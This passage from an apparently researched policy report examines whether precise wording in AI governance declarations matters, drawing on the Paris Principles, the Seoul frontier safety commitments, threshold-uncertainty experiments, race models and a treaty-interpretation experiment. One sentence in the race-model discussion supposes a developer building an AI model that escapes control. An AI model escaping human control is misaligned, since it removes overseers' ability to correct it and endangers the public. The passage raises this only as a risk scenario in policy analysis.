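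Staying out gives the United States limited protection, however, because other governments can write a threshold without it and may choose one that suits American companies less. Precision can also restrain whoever applies a rule, as American negotiators recognised in the talks on the International Criminal Court. A government has reason to want precise terms if it expects a rule, and open terms if it hopes to prevent one.

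Kratsios objects to who writes the definition and who may later enforce it, not to clarity itself. He named "regulatory certainty and clarity" as something American businesses need, and favoured rules for particular sectors and uses. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that he described policy frameworks as necessary in the same speech where he rejected global governance.

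### What Washington has agreed to

This helps explain why the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Its voluntary terms create no authority over American companies. Kratsios might have called it purely symbolic, but signing required little and pleased a host to whom he was offering American technology.

The incident channel with China is also compatible with rejecting global governance. Two governments can exchange warnings without giving a third party any power or limiting what their companies build. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported the agreement four days after Trump's UN speech. American officials have even been willing to discuss a particular hazard in this bilateral setting. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described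 a planned protocol to keep "non-state" actors from exploiting the most powerful models, a concern close to that of the Seoul ministers.

The United States also joins small groups when the subject suits it. In November it signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes the declaration's purpose as preventing the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology.

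Trump's statements are harder to reconcile. About a week after agreeing to the channel, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with six American technology companies, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported. In November, according to the Chinese foreign ministry, he called for cooperation on "super intelligence". He may see exchanging warnings as different from jointly restraining development, or he may say different things to different audiences.

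The channel between the United States and China will test how far the American objection goes. If the two governments publish a definition of an incident, others could borrow it as easily as one from a summit. They could keep it confidential, but then the companies that detect incidents first might not know which ones to report.

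## Whether imprecise wording changes what states do

American officials who fear a shared definition and campaigners who want one both assume that the wording of a non-binding text affects what governments do. This is difficult to test because negotiators tend to use firmer wording for easier tasks. Suppose the signatories of a declaration write that each government "shall" name a contact point for AI incidents within thirty days, and that it "may, as appropriate" limit the training of dangerous models. A year later, every government has a contact point and none has limited training. The wording may have had no effect, since naming an official is easy and limiting training could cost an industry billions.

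Selection effects make it hard to tell whether precise wording improves compliance. If negotiators reserve soft wording for hard tasks, a survey of treaties will find that states comply best with firm, exact provisions because those tasks are easier, even if the wording has no effect. Abbott and colleagues, who expected states to comply more with precise rules, acknowledged how hard it is to isolate the effect of a rule's form.

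One way to avoid this problem is to study an agreement in which accident, not difficulty, decided which provisions were worded firmly. Linos and Pegram (2016) did this in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, comparing three predictions. Sceptics about international law expect wording to make no difference, least of all in a non-binding text. Many negotiators expect firm wording to change what states do a lot and soft wording to change it a little. Linos and Pegram added the possibility that governments shift effort from tasks worded softly to those worded firmly, so that a soft provision could leave its subject worse off.

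### An agreement drafted in three days

The agreement was the Paris Principles of 1991, which are unrelated to the AI texts signed in the same city. They describe how a country should set up a national human rights institution, an independent agency that investigates abuses and advises on legislation. Fifty people from 35 countries met for a three-day workshop. Few expected it to produce a text, so many governments stayed away. Participants spent two days describing how their own institutions worked, while representatives of the Australian, French, Mexican and Philippine institutions wrote a draft behind the scenes. The full meeting adopted it on the last day without debate. Two years later the UN General Assembly endorsed it unchanged and without a vote, and some observers suspect that many delegations did not know what they were endorsing.

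The drafters had neither the time nor the information to reserve weak wording for requirements that governments would find hard to meet. They knew so little about Latin America's human rights ombudsmen, for example, that they mistakenly made several typical features of those offices optional or left them out.

Linos and Pegram recorded whether institutions in 107 countries had each of 22 safeguards. The Principles strongly recommend eight of these, including the power to start an investigation, and weakly recommend nine, including the power to hear complaints from individuals. The other five, such as protection of officials from dismissal without cause, are not in the Principles.

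Linos and Pegram found little sign that the strongly recommended safeguards were easier to implement, which would have brought back the selection problem. Institutions founded before the meeting had, on average, 63 per cent of the features that the drafters later recommended strongly and 64 per cent of those they later recommended weakly. The minutes show about equal controversy over the two groups. In a later survey, 36 experts rated the two groups equally difficult to implement, although they thought the strongly recommended features slightly more important.

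Institutions founded after the meeting had a 55 per cent chance of including a safeguard that the Principles omit, and a 74 per cent chance of including one that the Principles strongly recommend. A weak recommendation made no detectable difference. In Good Authority, Linos and Pegram describe the two figures as an increase, which a reader could take for a change over time, but the figures compare two kinds of safeguard in the same set of institutions.

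Linos and Pegram also compared institutions founded before and after the meeting. The percentages are the estimated chance that an institution had a given safeguard:

| Countries | Strongly recommended: before → after | Weakly recommended: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 65% → 78% | 65% → 58% |
| Democracies | 65% → 76% | 65% → 64% |
| Authoritarian states | 65% → 81% | 64% → 44% |

The fall of twenty points among authoritarian states is the most troubling result. It fits the third prediction, that a government that wants credit for a human rights agency, but doesn't want a powerful one, will build what critics can easily check and skimp on the rest. The evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the effect of strong recommendations, because different countries founded institutions in the two periods and the comparison included only 30 authoritarian states. Linos and Pegram call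 this finding tentative.

Chile shows how a government can use soft wording. The national human rights institution it created in 2009 had several strongly recommended features that were rare in Latin America, such as representation for civil society, but could not receive complaints from individuals. Antonio Viera-Gallo, the minister who introduced the bill, argued that under the Paris Principles this power was "not indispensable". A UN human rights representative objected that no other such institution in Latin America lacked it. Conservatives had already delayed the institution for years, fearing that it would reopen the crimes of the Pinochet era, so the wording did not create the desire for a weak agency, but it did provide a respectable argument for one. It even put some human rights advocates in the odd position of arguing against strict application of an international standard.

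Another possible explanation for the results is that governments after 1991 simply copied the human rights commission as a package, which would have produced much the same figures whatever verbs the drafters used. The strongly recommended features were mostly those of commissions, the model that the French and Australian participants knew, while the drafters tended to downgrade the features of ombudsmen. The Chilean debate counts against this explanation, since the minister argued from the status of one particular provision, but a few case studies cannot rule it out for a hundred countries.

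### Firm verbs and exact descriptions

The more serious limit for AI declarations is that Linos and Pegram did not test precision separately from firmness. They counted a recommendation as strong if it was precise, compulsory in tone and unconditional, and as weak if it failed any of these tests. In practice the classification mostly followed the verbs, with "shall" marking strong recommendations and "may" marking weak ones.

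The two provisions quoted in Good Authority show how much a provision's firmness can differ from its precision. The drafters wrote that an institution "may be authorized to hear and consider complaints", which is soft but describes fairly exactly what the institution would do. They also wrote that it "shall" have as broad a mandate as possible, which is firm but leaves much room to argue about what is possible. In Chile, the minister could defend leaving out the power to hear complaints because the verb was soft, even though the drafters had described the power quite exactly.

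Linos and Pegram give a reason to expect precision to matter as well. A state that promises to destroy 1,000 tons of a dangerous chemical and destroys 500 has clearly fallen short, but it could claim success if it had promised to destroy "substantial quantities". The same reasoning applies to a capability threshold, because a government cannot easily deny that a model has passed a named test. But this is an argument for why precise wording should work, whereas the data on human rights institutions mainly show that firm wording works.

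The effect of a declaration's wording may also depend partly on whether anyone grades compliance. A network of human rights institutions gave "A" grades to members that had all the strongly recommended features, and good grades brought status and speaking rights in some UN bodies. Linos and Pegram suspect that this helped those features spread. No comparable body grades governments on AI declarations.

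The study measured what governments wrote into their agencies' charters, not whether abuse declined. It also covers only countries that created an institution. Linos and Pegram found tentative evidence that China, Iran and Pakistan might have created one sooner if the strong recommendations had been softer, which supports the case for using broad wording to bring in reluctant states.

The finding on authoritarian states is also relevant to the complaint that frontier risks draw attention away from present harms. If a declaration set firm tasks on engineered pathogens and soft ones on surveillance, some governments might carry out the first and use that to excuse neglecting the second. They would lose that excuse if the wording on both were equally firm.

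### Two promises with the same deadline

At the Seoul summit of May 2024, companies and governments each promised to work on thresholds for severe risk before the summit in France on 10 and 11 February 2025. They worded their promises very differently, which allows a rough comparison closer to this report's subject.

Sixteen companies signed the first promise, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA). They agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the French summit. They would set out the thresholds at which a risk became intolerable, explain how they had chosen them, and say what they would do if a model reached one. In extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy the model. They also said that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold had been breached, but they did not agree on where any threshold should lie.

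The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU stated their "ambition" to develop threshold proposals before the same summit. In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, paired the two promises, saying that companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model and that countries would work together on thresholds at which risks became severe.

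The companies' record is mixed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by the model-testing organisation METR, notes that three of the sixteen, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had released detailed policies before they signed. Their frameworks cannot be a result of the Seoul promise, so the fair test is how many of the other thirteen published a policy.

By March 2025, according to METR's updated edition, seven of the thirteen had published frameworks: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI, whose framework was a draft. With the early three, that made ten of the original sixteen signatories. Four more companies had joined the promise after Seoul, and two of them, Magic and Nvidia, had also published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list, names six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the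 Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung had published other kinds of documents.

Fewer companies supplied the contents they had promised. METR found capability thresholds in the frameworks of eight of the original sixteen, and conditions for halting development in six. A watchdog group, The Midas Project (2025), applied a stricter standard nine days after the deadline. It judged that ten of the sixteen had not publicly met every part of the promise, gave six of them an F, and gave no company more than a B-minus. It found the risk thresholds vague at every company. METR lists Meta as having published a framework, but the Midas report rates it a failure. The results can differ because anyone can check whether a document exists, but deciding whether its thresholds are good enough takes judgement.

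Progress stopped after that first wave. METR's December 2025 edition shows that the same twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks, and the same nine had thresholds, as in the edition nine months earlier. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with evidence up to 3 June 2026, covers seven of the original signatories. Five had published a framework, but Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not, two years after promising to.

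Companies have been worse at keeping the most demanding part of the promise. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. Some made a pause depend on what competitors do. The companies had reserved the right in Seoul to change their approaches, provided they explained the changes publicly. So they mostly kept the promise to publish, which was easy to do and to check, and loosened the part that could keep a product off the market. That could be the strategic shift Linos and Pegram describe, or just the selection problem again, since stopping is much harder than publishing.

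### What the governments delivered

Governments' follow-through is harder to measure. Transformer reported that the draft for the French summit, dated eleven days before the summit opened, contained neither threshold proposals nor a plan to produce them. None of the three main declarations since then includes a threshold either.

The governments may still have kept their promise, because the ministers had written of "proposals for consideration" without saying who would write them, who would consider them, or whether anyone would publish them. A confidential paper passed between two safety institutes would have satisfied that wording. Outsiders can count the companies' frameworks because the companies promised to publish them, but they cannot tell from the public texts whether the governments produced any proposals. The loose wording made any lack of effort harder to demonstrate, whether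 or not it reduced the effort itself.

Some governments have since acted on thresholds by other means, mostly by telling companies to set them. METR's December edition quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories agree to define measurable risk tiers, and a California law that requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their own thresholds. Neither sets the shared threshold that the ministers had in mind.

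Other soft promises made in Seoul were kept. In the leaders' statement of intent (as published by the Australian Government), ten countries and the EU expressed a "shared ambition" to develop an international network for AI safety science. The statement set no deadline and used the same noun as the ministers, "ambition", yet the network existed by the end of the year. The ministers also wrote that they "look forward to" the final version of the scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio before the French summit, and it appeared in January 2025.

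These two cases make it harder to blame the word "ambition" for the missing thresholds, though both tasks were easier than setting thresholds. Several countries already had safety institutes that could form a network, and an interim version of the report was out before the ministers met. The ministers' verb did not commit them to anything, but the report was a specific product with authors and a due date. Its completion suggests that a weakly worded but specific promise can work when someone already has the job of carrying it out.

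### Other explanations for the gap

The companies produced more that the public can see than the governments did, but the two groups differed in much more than their wording:

- A company can publish a framework on its own authority. The ministers needed 27 countries and the EU to agree with each other.
- Each company chose its own thresholds and could keep them comfortable. A shared threshold would let foreign governments say that a country's leading model was too dangerous.
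- Companies could copy from three existing frameworks, and nothing similar existed for governments.
- Companies had customers and regulators to reassure, and watchdogs that graded them by name.
- The United States changed government three weeks before the deadline, and Britain, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit, had done so the previous July. France, the next host, had little interest in catastrophic risk.

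Any of these could explain the result even if the wording had no effect. The change of American government is perhaps the most obvious, since the Trump administration firmly rejects shared rules. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the previous administration had eight months to work on proposals.

The companies' record also suggests that wording was not decisive. All sixteen signed the same text, but six had not published a qualifying framework by March 2025. Where a company is based may matter more. Of the three Chinese developers in the Future of Life Institute's index (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek), only Z.ai signed in Seoul, and none has published a framework. Signing made no visible difference among these three, though they are too few to settle the question.

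The institute links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching compliance deadlines in the United States and the EU, so an update published this year is weak evidence of what the voluntary promise made in Seoul in 2024 achieved. The promise may still have had an indirect effect. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the American state bills on frontier AI that became law were the modest ones that matched existing industry practice. If the promise helped make published frameworks normal, it may have made them easier to require.

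Even without these complications, the Seoul commitments could not show the effect of precision alone, because the companies' promise was both firmer and more exact than the governments'. The Paris Principles are much better evidence, but they support only the fairly narrow conclusion that governments that have already decided to build something tend to include what a non-binding text firmly recommends, and that some leave out what it makes optional. The Seoul record is consistent with this, and it also shows that outsiders can count who kept a promise to publish a named document by a set date. Neither case tests whether a government would restrain a dangerous model because a declaration had defined "severe".

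## Whether cooperation fails when the danger line is uncertain

The ministers in Seoul wanted to identify the point at which risks from frontier models become severe, but nobody knows where that point lies. Economists have found, in theory and in the laboratory, that a group may fail to prevent a disaster when it does not know where the disaster begins, even if all its members would be better off paying to be safe. Supporters of precise definitions could cite these findings, but whether the findings support their case depends on why the groups fail.

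### The threshold game

Suppose N players each choose how much effort to make, at a cost of c per unit. If their total effort falls short of a threshold, every player loses X. For AI, effort could mean delaying a model or paying for tests and safeguards.

Suppose a disaster takes 20 from each of ten players if their contributions total less than 100, a threshold they all know, and each unit contributed costs 1. If nine players contribute 10 each, the tenth can save 10 by contributing nothing, but the total then falls to 90 and the tenth loses 20. Each player is pivotal, meaning that one player's choice decides whether the disaster happens. Everyone contributing 10 is therefore an equilibrium, because nobody gains by changing course alone. Everyone contributing nothing is also an equilibrium, because a single player's 10 units would be wasted. The players face a coordination problem, and talking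 to each other usually helps them solve it.

Now suppose that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width R. Within that range, each extra unit of effort lowers the chance of disaster by 1/R. It cuts the expected loss of the player who pays for it by X/R, and the expected loss of the whole group by NX/R. So

a selfish player pays only if X/R > c, while the group gains if NX/R > c.

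When R is 10, contributing an extra unit costs 1 and saves the contributor 2, so the players contribute. When R is 50, the unit still costs 1 but saves the contributor only 0.4. A selfish player therefore keeps the money, even though contributing it would have saved the ten players a total of 4. With these numbers, the incentive to contribute disappears once R exceeds 20.

The group also has to pay for the effort needed to reach the bottom of the range, which buys no safety by itself. The table includes that cost, for ranges centred on 100:

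| | Threshold known to be 100 | Between 95 and 105 | Between 75 and 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player's share of a fully safe total | 10 | 10.5 | 12.5 |
| Expected loss to one player who contributes nothing while the others pay | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Does a selfish player back out? | No | No | Yes |
| Loss to each player if everyone backs out | 20 | 20 | 20 |

With the widest range, ten players who each refuse to pay 12.5 lose 20 each. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all contributed, but each player does better by not contributing, whatever the others do.

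### Experiments with chips

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the theory on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips that cost €0.10 each and ten that cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but every member lost €15 if the group contributed fewer chips than a threshold. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, neither of which was binding. Half the groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, which they could not reach with the €0.10 chips alone. The other half knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, and a spinning wheel set it after they had contributed.

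When the threshold was known, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss, and in each of the two that failed, one student had contributed far less than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, none of the 20 groups avoided the loss. Four of them had contributed enough to have some chance of avoiding it, at most one in five, but all four lost on the spin of the wheel.

Barrett and Dannenberg also made the size of the loss uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, in half the groups of each kind. This had no significant effect. Even the smallest loss was more than the €6 that a fair share of 15 chips cost, so the students still had a good reason to pay. By analogy, governments that disagree about whether an engineered pandemic would kill one million people or ten million could still cooperate to prevent it, but disagreement about how much restraint would prevent it could be a bigger obstacle.

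Barrett and Dannenberg later tested ranges of different widths in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014). Each chip returned €0.05 to the student who contributed it, so an expensive chip had a net cost of €0.95. Dividing the €15 loss by €0.95 gives a predicted dividing line at a width of 15.8 chips.

| Threshold | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who contributed at least what they pledged |
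|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

As the theory predicted, cooperation broke down when the range for the danger line widened from 10 to 20. The other six groups in the 145–155 game each had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping the loss. But only half as many groups were certain to be safe as when the line was known. With only ten groups in each row, that difference could be chance or a real effect. The results in the top and bottom rows match those of 2012 exactly, so they seem to come from the same sessions rather than a replication.

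Groups still contributed more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold. In *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), groups without a threshold, whose chips brought only their small regular benefit, contributed 49 chips on average. Groups contributed 77 when the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200, and 151 when it was known. Most of the 77 were cheap chips, and only two students in a hundred contributed all their expensive ones.

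This is some support for naming a danger in a declaration even when nobody can locate it. It also suggests that such a declaration will lead to the less demanding kinds of effort. The companies that signed in Seoul acted similarly when they published safety frameworks but weakened their pledges to pause, although they had many other reasons to do so.

### Unknown odds and late warnings

The students in these games knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely. Governments have no agreed probabilities for where the danger line for AI lies. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2011), in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, tested the harder case of unknown probabilities with 300 students in groups of six. Each student had €40 and could contribute up to €4 in each of ten rounds. If a group missed the threshold, its members lost 90 per cent of their remaining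 money.

All ten groups that knew the threshold was €120 reached it. Other groups knew only that it lay between €0 and €240. Four of the 20 groups that knew how likely each possible threshold was contributed at least €120, compared with one of the 20 that did not know. In one version, the experimenters kept these probabilities unknown by basing them on how a student in another room, who wasn't told why, distributed 50 balls over a blank grid.

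Dannenberg and colleagues concluded that uncertainty does most harm when the probabilities are unknown too. A difference of three groups in 20 could easily be due to chance, but contributions were also especially low and erratic in the groups that didn't know the probabilities. How much a group gave was closely linked to how it began. In the version with the 50 balls, the group that contributed least gave €6 in the first round and €26 in all, while the top contributor gave €14 in the first round and €118 in all. Perhaps an early show of willingness encouraged the others, or some groups contained more generous people.

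Better science might narrow the range. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, used almost the same game with 240 people in Australia, but gave some groups a surprise warning after five rounds. The share of groups that contributed at least the expected threshold of $120 was as follows:

- 90 per cent when the threshold was known from the start;
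- 30 per cent when it could be anywhere from $0 to $240 throughout;
- 40 per cent when a warning narrowed the range to $84–156;
- 70 per cent when a warning narrowed it to $108–132.

The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. Success also rose from 30 to 70 per cent, but with only ten groups of each kind, that rise was not statistically significant.

In 2026 the same researchers ran a larger experiment in which the warning was also bad news. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell put 750 people into groups of five and gave each player 40 tokens. Some groups started with a threshold somewhere between 50 and 150 tokens, and learned halfway through that it was actually close to 150. They then contributed much more, but only 28 per cent of them reached 150 after a moderately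 precise warning and 36 per cent after a very precise one. Groups that had faced a range of 100–200 from the start did about as well, at 28 per cent. Players could contribute at most four tokens a round, so groups that had held back early found it hard to catch up.

Two of their other results suggest that cooperation depends on how much players must give up to be safe, as well as on uncertainty. When groups knew the threshold was 150 tokens, players had to give up three-quarters of their tokens on average, and only 64 per cent of groups reached it. When the expected threshold was 100, uncertainty did not reduce contributions. Every group that knew this threshold reached 100 tokens, as did 80 per cent of those that knew only that it lay between 50 and 150. Hurlstone and colleagues think the most likely reason is that their range was narrower than in earlier games of this type.

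Research to locate the threshold also has to be paid for. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model, with AI among its examples, in which players can buy knowledge of the threshold before they act. Cheap information makes groups more likely to succeed, but expensive information makes them less likely to, and a selfish player will never pay more for it than the cost of contributing. When buyers share what they learn, groups begin to cooperate at lower levels of risk. This is an argument for governments to pool the results of tests on AI models, although the players copy successful neighbours and do not negotiate as states do. Deliberately false information also reduced success in the model, while random errors in passing information on did not.

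### Natural lines and agreed lines

The students knew what a chip was, what counted as reaching the threshold, and what they would lose if they missed it, but they did not know where the wheel would stop. Governments can use a declaration to settle what they mean by a dangerous capability, but not to find out how capable a model must be before a terrorist group using it would succeed. These experiments are therefore not evidence that vague wording makes cooperation fail.

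The threshold in the game is natural, so crossing it causes harm whatever anyone has agreed. Governments can also choose a line themselves, as they did with two degrees of warming. Suppose ten governments face the earlier game with a range of 75–125, and declare that they will treat 125 as the threshold and contribute 12.5 each. The declaration does not change any payoff. A government that contributes nothing still saves 12.5 and adds only 5 to its own expected losses, because the real threshold has not moved.

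The laboratory groups were free to try this, but it did not help them much. In the 2012 experiment, students who faced an uncertain threshold proposed an average target of 166 chips and pledged almost 16 each, but contributed only 77 per group. In the experiment by Dannenberg and colleagues, only one of the 40 groups facing uncertainty collected as much as its members had first proposed.

An agreed line changes behaviour if governments are penalised for crossing it. Suppose the other governments impose a penalty, F, on any government that contributes less than its share. A government that backs out then loses 5 + F and saves 12.5, so F has to be more than 7.5 to deter it. The penalty can be much smaller than the disaster, because it only has to make up the difference between what a government saves by backing out and what it risks. But if the government expects the others to impose the penalty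 only half the time, F has to be more than 15.

Precise wording helps here, because allies who want to avoid a quarrel have less excuse to overlook it when a government has plainly crossed an exact line. But without a penalty, a precise line leaves governments' incentives unchanged. The meeting that leaders proposed in the September 2026 call would do little harm to an offending government unless the others were prepared to act afterwards.

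Barrett and Dannenberg draw a similar conclusion for climate policy. Where "Mother Nature" does not enforce cooperation, they write, agreeing on a collective target matters less than negotiating ways to enforce it. Their main example is the Montreal Protocol, whose parties restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Another is the treaty on oil pollution from tankers, which set a technical standard that became more worthwhile for each country as others adopted it. Governments could perhaps do something similar for AI by allowing into their markets only models that meet a shared safety standard. That would work only if those markets were large enough to matter to developers.

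States that threaten each other over red lines face the same difficulty. Altman and Powers (2022), in *When Redlines Fail*, point out that an adversary can ignore a red line. Altman's earlier dissertation, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), treats a crisis as a contest in which one state sets red lines and the other tries to make gains by fait accompli, acting before anyone can stop it. A developer that trained a model past an agreed capability threshold and announced it afterwards would be using this tactic. Other states could no longer prevent the training and would have to decide whether to punish it.

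### What the game leaves out

The students' only gain from missing the threshold was the chips they saved. AI developers can also gain customers, investment and military advantage by moving faster than their rivals. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes these gains in a model of two firms. Each firm chooses a speed, from pausing to racing, while safety research advances at a steady pace. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

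If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, they hold back and let safety catch up, without any government telling them to. In between, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Two equally advanced firms are both better off pacing than racing forever when

effective disaster rate ≥ (1 − g)(α − β),

where g is the speed of safety progress as a share of full racing speed, α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. The right-hand side is the extra profit growth that the firms give up by pacing. But in the middle range each firm will still race if it expects the other to, even though both would do better by pacing.

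Both firms know the level of safety exactly, so the model can't be used to test how uncertainty about the danger line affects cooperation. In the model, restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its newest capabilities for a while, because it can build up a lead before its rival reacts. A promise to disclose internal capabilities might therefore help cooperation more than a better definition of danger would.

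Other models give less reason to expect restraint. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), every player bears the loss from a catastrophe and the loss cancels out when each decides how soon to deploy, so even a very large catastrophe deters no one. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can be deterred, probably because a leader who pauses reduces the danger, whereas a player in *Strategic Preemption* who expects a rival to deploy anyway gains no safety by waiting. Which model is closer to the truth depends on how far ahead the leading developer is and whether the others would also stop.

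Another difference is that a generous student could make up for a mean one by adding chips, whereas restraint by nine companies does not cancel the danger if a tenth builds an AI model that escapes control. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, the risk depends only on the more advanced firm.

The size of the loss matters too. In the worked example, cooperation broke down once the range was wider than 20, because the loss was 20 and a unit of effort cost 1. A government that valued the loss at 1,000 would have reason to contribute until the range was wider than 1,000. If a frontier risk threatens millions of lives, uncertainty about the line might not weaken the incentive much. But this incentive depends on governments believing in the danger. The students all knew that a threshold existed and what they would lose by missing it, while the Trump administration has dismissed such risks as speculative.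 A government that puts the expected loss near zero has no reason to contribute, even if others define the line exactly.

Finally, the players were mostly equals. Few of the 90 states that signed in New Delhi have a frontier developer to restrain, so the number of players whose effort counts may be closer to two than to 90. A smaller group has less of a free-rider problem. With two players instead of ten, the group gains from an extra unit only up to a range of 40, not 200, so there are fewer cases in which the group would gain but its members still refuse to contribute. But two powerful players have more reason to watch each other's lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two unequal states competing to build superintelligence. In the model, whether they pause, race, or need to trust each other depends on the gap between them and on how bad each thinks a catastrophe would be.

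Unequal groups can still cooperate. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which the rules made three poor players contribute the maximum for three rounds while three rich players contributed nothing. Once they were free to choose, the rich players still contributed much less than the poor ones. When the players could make non-binding pledges, the rich ones signalled that they would make up the difference, the poor ones trusted them, and far more groups avoided disaster. These players knew where the threshold for disaster was, so the experiment does not show that pledges would work as well when it is uncertain.

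## Whether precise definitions survive new technology

Even if governments agreed on what makes a model dangerous, new technology could make their definition obsolete. Canfil illustrates the problem with Hart's park. If the town had banned "horse-drawn carriages" from the park in 1885, everyone would have known what the rule meant. But the first "horseless carriage" appeared a year later, and its owner could have driven it into the park without breaking the rule. A ban on "vehicles" would have covered the car without an amendment.

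His theory starts from the Lotus principle, named after a 1927 international court case, which holds that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit. A specific list of prohibited things therefore implicitly permits everything else, including things not yet invented. A general term, unlike a vague one, clearly covers any new thing of the right type. He therefore expects specific rules to work well until technology changes, while general rules keep working after it does.

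### A satellite treaty in 2039

Canfil tested this on 450 law students and lawyers, most of whom he recruited through national security law societies at American law schools. They came from 62 countries, and about a third were not American. He describes 41 per cent as having practice experience, but *Supplementary Material for Convergent Flexibility* defines that group to include third-year law students. Participants wrote legal advice in a contest with about $25,000 in prizes, and the median one spent more than two hours on it.

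The scenario is set in 2039. Every country has ratified an Orbital Convention that limits each of them to 1,000 "restricted" satellites. One country has invented a new satellite, XNS, and would exceed its limit if XNS counted as restricted. Participants had to say whether it did. Canfil randomly varied three things, which made eight versions of the exercise:

- **Technology.** The familiar XNS differed from earlier satellites only in small ways. The novel one followed a path that never exactly repeats, shaped by the gravity of the Earth, Moon and Sun together.
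- **Treaty text.** The specific definition of a restricted satellite referred, for example, to a "planetary barycenter". The less specific one referred to a "gravitational centerpoint", which need not belong to a planet.
- **Client.** Some participants advised a neutral UN registration authority. Others advised the government that had invented XNS and considered it a top national priority.

Canfil combined each participant's answer with their stated confidence on a scale from −3 (certainly permitted) to +3 (certainly restricted). The coefficients of his simplest model imply these averages for participants who advised the neutral authority:

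| | Familiar satellite | Novel satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Specific text | +2.2 | −2.0 |
| Less specific text | +0.6 | +1.1 |

Participants given the specific text confidently applied it to the familiar satellite but mostly declined to apply it to the novel one. Those given the less specific text leaned towards restriction in both cases, though not strongly. The specific text worked much better than the less specific one for the kind of satellite the drafters had in mind.

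Two figures in Canfil's article are easy to mistake for average ratings. The figure of −4.837 for the specific text and the novel satellite is an interaction, meaning the difference between two differences. It cannot be an average because the rating scale stops at −3. Making the satellite novel lowered the rating by about 4.2 points under the specific text and raised it by about 0.6 under the less specific text, a difference of about 4.8 points. The figure of 1.659 for the familiar satellite is the gap between the two texts' ratings, not the specific text's own rating.

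Working for the government lowered the rating by only about a quarter of a point, which could easily be due to chance. An average fall of much more than 0.6 points is unlikely. When the model lets the client's effect vary, the government's advisers rated the familiar satellite 0.6 points lower under the less specific text, a result just short of statistical significance. This is weak evidence that lawyers try to please their client when the wording gives them room to do so.

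The client had more effect on the reasons participants gave for restriction. Advisers to the neutral authority tended to rely on the plain meaning of the treaty, while the government's advisers wrote more about credibility and legitimacy. One recommended against further investment "to avoid the appearance of noncompliance".

### What the experiment leaves unsettled

The less specific definition contained two general provisions and two vague ones, and nobody read a definition that was only general or only vague. Canfil argues that generality must have produced the restrictive readings, because earlier research links vagueness to evasion. This is plausible but partly an inference. A group that read only vague provisions would have tested it directly.

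The specific text failed because it defined satellites partly by a feature that the novel one changed, much as the imaginary ban on carriages mentioned the horse. A definition that was just as exact about weight or altitude might have covered both satellites. So the experiment shows that a precise definition fails when new technology changes a feature that the definition specifies, but it doesn't show how often drafters will choose such a feature.

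The less specific text produced "convergent" readings only on average. The average readings for different satellites and clients were close together, but individual participants disagreed with each other more than readers of the specific text did. Their ratings typically lay 2.2 points from the model's predictions, according to the supplementary material, while the published totals imply no more than about 1.4 points for readers of the specific text. For ratings to vary that much on this scale, at least one in six readers of the less specific text must have judged the satellite permitted, so a government that wanted to launch XNS could have found a competent lawyer to support it.

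Readers of the specific text mostly agreed with each other, even when they concluded that the rule did not apply. An obvious gap is in one way better than a dispute, because governments know what to fix. But they usually need the consent of the state that benefits from the gap.

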